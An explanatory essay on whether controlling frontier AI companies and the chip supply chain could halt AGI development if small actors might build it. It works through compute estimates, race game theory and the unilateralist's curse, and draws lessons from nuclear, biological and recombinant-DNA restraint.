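# Can AGI Development Be Halted by Controlling Large Companies If a Small Actor Could Build It?

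## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, and many people expect one of these frontier developers to reach AGI first. Some of them think that would be dangerous and want governments to prevent it. These companies are the obvious ones to control first because they are few, rich and easy to find.

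The usual reply is that stopping the large companies would have no lasting effect, because curiosity and competition will always push someone smaller to finish the work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and wrote that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. The others in that essay are rival companies and authoritarian states, none of them small. Oblinger comes closer to the small-actor argument in *Cant Stop*, by claiming that the remaining gap to AGI probably does not involve things that are easy to monitor, such as large training runs.

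The opposing argument starts from the hardware supply chain. According to PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip features, only TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips and only Nvidia designs them. Controlling these three companies would therefore mean controlling everyone who needs their products. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, adds that societies have sometimes refused to deploy dangerous technologies and could do so again.

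### The premises

Written out, the inevitability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will always want to build AGI.
2. A small actor, meaning a developer outside the few frontier developers, will be able to build it.
3. Control of the large companies does not reach small actors.

Therefore, control of the large companies cannot halt AGI.

The wish to build AGI (premise 1) comes from curiosity and competition, and competition is the better documented. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even the 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and who want the option of slowing down, wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. Whether such pressure always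 prevents restraint is partly a historical question, which can be examined through technologies that scientists or states wanted to build and could have built, but didn't.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that a small actor could build AGI. This is a prediction with no date. The relevant evidence concerns what frontier development needs and who supplies it, how fast the cost falls, how much a small developer can copy or borrow from a large one, and whether there is a far cheaper method that a clever team could find. The premise is also not fully independent of controls on large companies. If the improvements that would make AGI cheap come mostly from those companies' own research, stopping them would slow the small actor too.

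Premise 3 is clearly true of a law that binds named companies, since an order to OpenAI does not bind a hobbyist. It is much less clearly true of a rule about chips, which binds anyone who needs them. Serious proposals for a halt, such as the US–China agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regulate hardware for that reason. The important questions are then how small a group of chips inspectors could find, and how governments and companies have behaved when someone tried to restrain the leading developers.

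### Halt, delay and pacing

Readers can easily take the word "halt" in the conclusion to mean more than the premises support. A halt stops development towards AGI for as long as the rule is kept. A delay only makes AGI arrive later than it otherwise would. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

Suppose that all three premises are true, and that a small actor first becomes able to build AGI in 2040, while the large companies, left alone, would have built it in 2028. (Both dates are invented.) Controlling the large companies would not halt AGI development, because somebody would build AGI in 2040 anyway, but it would delay it by twelve years. The inevitability argument does not rule out such a delay, so people who use it to show that control is pointless also need the premise that the delay would be too short to be worth having.

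That further premise might be true, depending on who is left outside the rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint US–China pause without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. They want a halt that could last for decades, so their draft tries to cover the whole world. However, the estimates measure the time needed to reach the existing frontier, and AGI may be some way beyond it.

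A pause also weakens over time, even if everybody obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so a secret project that breaks the rule in year five needs less time to reach the level of AI capability at which development was paused than one that breaks it in year one. A pause intended as a halt can therefore become a delay without anybody planning it.

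Pacing is less restrictive than halting. As Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he later called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed one form of pacing. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

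Pacing works only if the slowed leaders stay ahead of everyone the limits do not bind. A small actor three years behind does not make pacing fail, but one three months behind might.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small needs many years. He also estimates that one of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve the next one, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would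 ease off the accelerator, while Häggström wants the car stopped. If Häggström is right about the danger, it is little reassurance that the inevitability argument doesn't rule out pacing.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a government would need largely the same infrastructure to halt AI development as to slow or steer it, above all the ability to see what large groups of chips are doing. If monitoring failed altogether, neither a halt nor an enforced slowdown would work. If it missed only a few very small groups of chips, a slowdown could continue, but the success of a halt would depend on what someone could build with those chips.

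### How small is small

Working out what a small actor could build requires counting the calculations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, through an enormous number of these calculations. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second.

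Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had tended to assume higher figures.

AI chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting and to moving data between chips. At 40% of peak, one H100 delivers about 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, or about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a year, and 16 of them deliver about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year.

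This rate is on the cautious side. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the slower rate, the same chips need 18 days and about five years. This 2.5-fold difference is far smaller than the gaps between one size of actor and the next.

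| Actor | H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | FLOP in a year | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with one GPU | 1 at most | $30,000 | 1.3×10^22 | 8,000 years |
| A group | 16 | $500,000 | 2×10^23 | 500 years |
| A firm | 1,000 | $30 million | 1.3×10^25 | 8 years |
| A project | 10,000 | $300 million | 1.3×10^26 | 9½ months |
| A covert state programme | 10,000 to 100,000 | $300 million to $3 billion | 1.3×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 | 1 to 9½ months |

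The $500,000 for 16 H100s is Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025, and the other costs scale it up or down. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that most AI developers use. The one in a home computer is slower than an H100, hence the "at most". The size of the state programme comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, which concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed them. The chips for such a programme would cost up to about $3 billion, so it is small only compared with the frontier developers, and it is not what most people would picture as a "small actor".

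The times in the last column are for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is only a ceiling on what most of the 2026 Claude models used. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. The times cover one successful run, without the experiments and failures that come before it, by a small actor whose methods are already as good as Anthropic's. A real project could therefore take longer. It could also take less time, because methods improve every year and nobody would continue a 500-year run when better ones were available. The times are also much shorter for a lower target. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. A firm with 1,000 H100s could do that in about three months, while a group with 16 would need 15 years.

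So "a small actor could build it" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how many chips the actor has. The inevitability argument can go wrong by switching from one size of actor to another partway through. A person with one GPU could plausibly escape every regulator, but would need 8,000 years to finish a frontier-scale run. A covert state programme is a more convincing candidate for finishing one, but it needs a building, a large power supply and many thousands of chips from a short list of suppliers. For the argument to succeed, an actor in a single row of the table has to satisfy all three premises by wanting to build AGI, being able to build it, and staying out of regulators' reach.

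### Training a model and running one

All of these figures are for training. Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less equipment. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few.

The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the developer has published their weights. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a model of that size, and the group with 16 H100s can run a model that it would have needed many years to train.

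Governments would find training much easier to control than inference. A frontier training run uses thousands of expensive chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inference requires only a copy of the weights and a modest cluster, and copies are hard to track. Barnett notes that developers keep many instances and saved versions of a model on different machines during training. Even a company that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival state.

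Barnett concludes that restraint has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. He extends this to models that can do AI research, since their owners could use inference alone to find cheaper training methods. He also warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference is a feature of current methods and may blur. Developers can already get better results from some models by running them longer.

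A small actor therefore has two ways to get AGI. It can train one itself, in which case the table applies, or it can download or steal the weights of an AGI that a large company has trained. Controlling the large companies can block the second way, because if none of them trains an AGI, there are no weights to copy.

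## Whether curiosity and competition make AGI inevitable

Premise 1 of the inevitability argument, that someone will always want to build AGI, depends on two motives. Curious researchers want to see whether they can build it, and rivals fear what happens if someone else builds it first. Both motives are real, but it doesn't follow that AGI is inevitable, partly because people use "inevitable" for several different claims.

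### What "inevitable" can mean

The strongest claim of inevitability is that AGI will be built whatever anyone does. Hardly anyone can believe this literally, since a war that ended industrial civilisation would prevent it. A much more modest claim is that AGI will be built unless people coordinate to stop it. Most campaigners for a halt agree with this, which is why they campaign, and it is no reason to think they will fail.

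Another claim is that people eventually build every feasible technology as long as research continues. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) called a version of this the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research and development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom points out that this could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

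He finds the idea plausible because general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that "even a tiny effort will succeed". A small actor might then be able to build it, and funding decisions would change when people get the capability but not whether they get it.

This conjecture does not prove that AGI cannot be halted, even though it would still apply during a halt to AI, because science as a whole would continue. It sets no date, so it is compatible with a halt of two hundred years. Using it to show that a permanent halt must fail is also circular, because such a halt would be a case of people being able to develop a capability and never doing so, which is one of the two ways Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Bostrom also does not think that the history of technology had to go as it did. He allows that the Industrial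 Revolution might never have happened in a re-run of history.

The inevitability argument needs to show only that AGI will come whatever governments do to the large companies, which is a limited version of the boldest claim. Bostrom describes how scientists defend such claims in a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2022) quotes in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. They argue that the more powerful a promised capability is, the surer we can be that "somebody, somewhere, will be motivated to pursue it". Grace believes that Bostrom himself rejects this reasoning. Its weak point is the assumption that someone motivated to pursue a capability will succeed, since success depends on how strong the motive is, who has it, and what they can afford.

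### Curiosity

The best-known statement about scientific curiosity comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet ..." he said at his 1954 security clearance hearing, and the argument about what to do with it comes afterwards (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He was talking about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of scientists he chaired had advised the US government not to develop it. Their objection, he testified, was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". By early 1951 physicists had a much better design, and he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of that design in 1949.

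Oppenheimer was therefore describing how a good idea weakens scruples people already have. His testimony is strong evidence of this, because he said the committee's later advice on the programme never again mentioned the moral and political issues. It is weaker evidence that curiosity gets large projects started, since the US government was paying for the work and was worried about the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer also said that without the good ideas of 1951 the bomb would probably still not have existed in 1954, so wanting the bomb was not enough to produce it.

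Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in developing deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, used to quote Oppenheimer's remark. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton, who did not expect AI before 2070, replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

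By 2023 Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeats a New York Times report that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer. Instead he said, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023), which he called "the normal excuse". He told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator that until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant. So his willingness to follow his curiosity depended on how dangerous he thought the result would be, although he was 75 and had already done the work when he changed his mind.

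Every researcher in a field may be able to say truthfully that "somebody else would have" done their work, since any one of them is replaceable. That doesn't mean the work would get done if most of them stopped.

People driven by curiosity also have trouble paying for large projects. The New Yorker recounts that researchers struggled for decades to make deep learning work because their hardware was too weak. Curious people had kept working on the idea, but progress came after 2010, with large collections of data and cheap, powerful processors made for video games and paid for by gamers. Companies then put in money, including Google, which reportedly spent half a billion dollars on the AI company DeepMind.

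A curious millionaire could buy 16 H100s, but buying a thousand or more would take funding from a government, an investor or a very rich enthusiast. A ban would deter most investors, because nobody could openly sell the result.

Law and reputation also restrain researchers. Grace notes that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. She also thinks that stigma has slowed research into human intelligence. Scientists care about credit too. When Leo Szilárd and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from Germany in the 1940s, they looked for ways to make up for the credit scientists would lose by not publishing. Scientists could send a paper to a journal to establish that they were first and ask it to delay publication, and Szilárd suggested offering funding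 to people who kept their results secret. Researchers on a secret AGI project could not publish, and they would get no credit unless the project succeeded.

None of this would stop a hobbyist who wants neither money nor recognition. But that person probably has one GPU, which provides far too little computing power for a frontier-scale training run with current methods.

### Competition as a game

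Competition can raise much more money than curiosity can. Whether it forces anyone to build AGI is easier to see in a small game. Two developers of similar strength, A and B, each choose either to hold (stop working towards AGI) or to race. If both hold, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. Any racing also costs both of them D, the expected loss from a catastrophe, meaning its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. The numbers are invented. These are A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image:

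| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0: A holds | 6 | 2 |
| D = 0: A races | 10 | 5 |
| D = 5: A holds | 6 | −3 |
| D = 5: A races | 5 | 0 |

When D is 0, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the situation to people who favour racing.

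When D is 5, A does best by copying B. If B holds, A gets 6 by holding and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by holding and 0 by racing. Both holding is now a stable outcome because neither developer gains by switching alone, but both racing is stable too. Both holding becomes stable at D = 4, where racing alone yields 10 minus the expected loss of 4, the same 6 that each developer gets when both hold.

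Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding. A's expected payoff is 5 + 5p − D from racing and 2 + 4p − D + pD from holding, so holding is better when p is greater than 3/(D − 1). At D = 5, A has to be more than 75% confident that B will hold. This threshold falls to about 33% at D = 10 and 10% at D = 31.

Competition compels a developer to race only if the developer thinks the danger is fairly small or cannot get enough assurance that its rival will pause. The US Treasury Secretary's statement that the Chinese won't pause expresses a belief about another government. It might be correct, but inspections or negotiations could change that belief.

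Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states choose whether to pause or race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider losing control of ASI bad enough relative to the benefit of winning safely, a moratorium is in each state's interest. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when it is uncertain whether anyone can build ASI at all. Racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level.

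In some versions of their model, a state should pause even if its rival races. This is never true in the game above, because one racer does as much damage as two. If one racer instead caused an expected loss of 5 and two caused a loss of 9, A would get −3 by holding while B raced and −4 by racing too.

Grace makes a related point with a spreadsheet. In one of her examples, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. Putting all your effort into safety cuts your chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work also benefits the rival. The best choice is still to put everything into safety, because a fairly safe win by the rival is better than an unsafe win by you.

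Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan models a race that has already begun, in which a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Because the harm is the same whoever wins, it cancels out when the players decide whether to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter them. The same thing happens in the small game when B races. A gets 5 − D by racing and 2 − D by holding, a difference of 3 however large D becomes.

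Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players choose before the race starts, whereas Tan's assume the rival will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival will race regardless of what you do. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it will not, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which is extreme even for AGI.

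Tan thinks rules can stop such a race by making unsafe deployment expensive for the developer responsible or by making the winner share the prize. In the small game, a fine of slightly more than 4 on any developer that races makes holding the better choice in every case, even at D = 0. If instead a lone racer had to split the winnings equally with the developer that held, each would get 6 − D, and holding would be better at any D above 0. But someone has to enforce either rule, and regulators can't enforce it against a small actor they can't find.

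*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) offers a little evidence on how real players behave. It uses a game in which two companies race, choosing between safe and unsafe development over an average of nine rounds. In any single round, the unsafe choice earns more points, at 2.4 against 1.0 if the other company plays safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if it does not. The company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100, but a company that chose unsafe development may lose everything it earned. Frontier language models adopted extreme policies, while human players varied more. This variation counts somewhat against the idea that the same incentives push everyone into racing, but if people vary enough, some of them will race. Losing points in a laboratory game is also not much like losing a geopolitical contest.

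While the large companies are working towards AGI, a firm with 1,000 H100s has little chance of getting there first, so the prospect of winning gives it little reason to try. A halt that bound only the large companies would improve its chances. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern between states, where a leader that fears catastrophe may pause while a laggard that fears it less races to overtake. However, their laggard is a superpower, and they model only two players because so few have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

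### The number of actors

Restraint is harder to sustain with more than two actors. If each of n actors able to build AGI has a 1% chance per year of abandoning restraint, independently of the others, the probability that none does so in a given year is 0.99 to the power n. That is 95% with five actors and 0.7% with 500.

The chance that someone defects grows with time, as it does with the number of actors. Five actors have about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a defection and a 22% chance of getting through thirty. For a 95% chance over thirty years, each actor's risk of defecting would have to be about 1 in 3,000 per year. A decades-long halt therefore requires very reliable restraint from every actor able to break it, even if there are only a handful.

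Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects n to grow. In a passage Grace quotes, he predicts that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He adds that "increasingly weak actors" will follow, and that restraint by the powerful only delays disaster unless hardware and software both stop improving everywhere. His prediction depends on premise 2, that a small actor will be able to build AGI, because curious amateurs who cannot build it do not add to n.

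The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If inspectors stopped nine out of ten attempts, the annual risk from each actor would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a year without AGI with 500 actors would rise from 0.7% to 61%.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Real actors live under similar laws, read the same news and buy from the same suppliers. In the extreme case, all of them would defy a halt together in one year out of a hundred and none would in the other 99, so the chance that nobody defied it in a given year would be 99% whether there were five actors or 500. For a given average risk per actor, shared causes generally make it more likely that nobody acts. They can also raise every actor's risk at once. For example, a published method for building AGI cheaply would increase both the number of capable actors and their temptation to use it.

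The risk might not be close to zero even if every capable actor were well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, N agents each estimate how much good or harm an initiative would do to everybody. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

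Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The agents are neither selfish nor biased on average, but the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits and had not. By the same reasoning, the first actor to break a halt on AGI would probably be one that underestimated the danger.

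The agents can correct for this by sharing evidence, by following a common rule or vote, or by demanding a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each agent in a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1. These remedies only work on people who accept them. Scientists may be especially reluctant to accept them because, as Bostrom and colleagues observe, their profession rewards originality and being first. The curse can also work in the opposite direction. If a treaty needs every country's consent, the country that thinks worst of it can block it, which makes a worldwide halt harder to negotiate.

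Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions usually keep it under control. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of enormous harm, and gives future AI as an example that combines all three.

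Armstrong was less worried about small companies than large ones, because governments can more easily use regulation to remove a small company's product after it has caused harm. That reasoning makes sense for a product with few users, but it is much less reassuring for an AGI that its owner could copy onto other people's computers.

### Technologies that people leave alone

Grace questions an assumption shared by all of these arguments, that people cannot resist a sufficiently valuable technology. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning among the technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns.

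Technologies sometimes go undeveloped for years even when nobody is holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. The incentive was strong, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Grace argues that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand, for example, because they know it would do them no good. If building AGI would probably kill the builder, good information might be enough to stop most people from trying. Grace concedes that irrational people and people with unusual values might still try. There might be no such people among five capable actors, but there would almost certainly be some among 500.

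Most of her examples are also delays. Serious work on penicillin began eleven years after Fleming observed the mould it came from, and power companies run nuclear reactors in many countries. Human cloning is closer to a halt. The list is good evidence for Grace's main point, that the economic forces behind a technology are finite, but it is poor evidence that people can resist them forever. She doesn't claim they can. She writes that "you probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever" and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, although she suspects that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more.

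One objection to Grace's argument is that AI is worth more than any technology on her list. Sharpe agrees with her that AGI is not inevitable, but admits that the economic and military incentives to build it may be much greater than those for the technologies that people restrained in the past. Developers can also make money from AI before they reach AGI. Bostrom told The New Yorker that a 1% improvement in Amazon's book recommendation algorithm is already worth a lot, whereas a vaccine earns nothing until regulators approve it.

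Grace answers that the value of a technology must include the harm it does to its makers. An AGI that destroys them is worthless to them, however much a safe one would have earned. This is right, but it will only influence developers who expect their own AGI to go wrong. In the two-developer game, these are the developers who already believe that D is large.

Other critics object that slowing AI has drawbacks. The careful companies might slow down while reckless ones went ahead. Safety research might be more productive with more advanced systems, in which case an early pause would help researchers less than a later one. People alive today might miss cures that advanced AI would have found. Grace thinks that narrower AI could supply many of the medical benefits, and that the argument about when to do safety research could support either side.

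A person could accept all of these objections and still think a halt was possible. But the harms of delay would make a halt harder to maintain, because anyone who thought the delay was causing deaths would have a well-meant reason to break it.

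## What past restraint of dangerous technology shows

Grace's examples show that people do hold back valuable technologies, at least for a time. Whether anyone could hold back AGI in the same way depends on what made the restraint possible. It helps to ask, for each technology, what was scarce, who could have built it, whether restraint held, and how much harm one breach did.

### Nuclear weapons

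The scarce input for a nuclear weapon is fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is difficult and expensive to make. The necessary knowledge was scarce only briefly. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda writes that the builders of the first bomb already knew no essential secret could keep others from making one. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments have since concentrated on controlling the material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting it to weapons.

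Few experts expected non-proliferation to work. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, made the inevitability argument about the bomb, observing that every country able to build it had done so (cited in Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in Asterisk). In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although about two dozen others keep some capacity to build them.

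Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen) and ten acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads. Nearly half of the 31 never launched a programme, while most of those that did acquired weapons, so restraint worked mainly by discouraging governments from starting.

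Robichaud gives several reasons why more countries didn't start nuclear weapons programs. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without the bomb. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporters tightened their controls, and countries that cheated later risked sanctions or air strikes. Most governments also came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a weak barrier at first, and strengthening it took three decades and several shocks.

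Nuclear inspections have had large gaps. Under the basic agreement, the IAEA inspects only what a country declares. In the 1990s it discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. Stricter rules followed, but they apply only in the about 140 states that have accepted them. Robichaud concludes that "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience".

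A country can also refuse to admit inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared last year, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). The IAEA had verified the stockpile before the strikes, so governments at least know what is missing, but nobody has a comparable record of the world's AI chips.

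North Korea's breach of nuclear controls made the world more dangerous but did not lead dozens of other countries to build their own weapons. Each additional bomb still requires fissile material, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The encouraging lesson for AGI is that a confident and widely shared forecast of inevitability was wrong. Robichaud thinks computing power is probably AI's equivalent of fissile material. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that it is probably easier to prevent a very large data centre than uranium centrifuges, because so few companies can make the chips.

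AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Panda adds that inspectors know how much uranium or plutonium to look for because physics largely determines how much is dangerous, but nobody can name the equivalent amount of compute.

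A deeper problem is that non-proliferation limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the states that had the bomb kept building more. At the end of the Cold War the two superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. A halt to AGI development would have to bind the leading developers before any of them succeeded, and without an event like Hiroshima to learn from. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons both followed the use of those weapons.

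*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in the 1940s because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If that is right, the United States and China are unlikely to agree to halt AGI development while either thinks it can win the race safely.

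### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Inspectors would also have no obvious equivalent of fissile material to count, since much of the equipment has ordinary medical and industrial uses.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

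The Soviet breach of the convention weakens the hope that a covert state programme would be too big to hide. The treaty survived, partly because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, but a secret AGI programme could do damage without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. More optimistically, the convention had no inspectors, so it is weak evidence about a treaty with them, and a large AI data centre should be harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs much more electricity.

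A much smaller actor, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and by most estimates hundreds of millions of dollars. As far as investigators could establish, its biological attacks harmed nobody. The cult then turned to nerve gas, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

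The authorities did not stop the cult's biological work. It failed in large part because of how the cult was organised. Its leader gave important jobs to loyal followers, and secrecy made it hard to get advice from experienced outsiders. A secret AGI project would have similar trouble recruiting, and money alone might not make up for it.

However, AI developers can learn from published papers and code, and if an experiment fails, they can try again the next day. They don't need to handle anything that might kill them. Aum is also a single group, so its failure is weak evidence that the next twenty rich and determined small actors would all fail.

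### Genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Expertise limited who could do this work, and only a modest number of laboratories had it. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. About seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

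Asilomar is a good precedent for pacing research. Competitive, curious scientists stopped when respected colleagues asked them to, without a treaty or police. But they gave up only a few months of work and expected to return to their field. Asking AI researchers to accept a halt of several decades would mean asking them to give up their careers.

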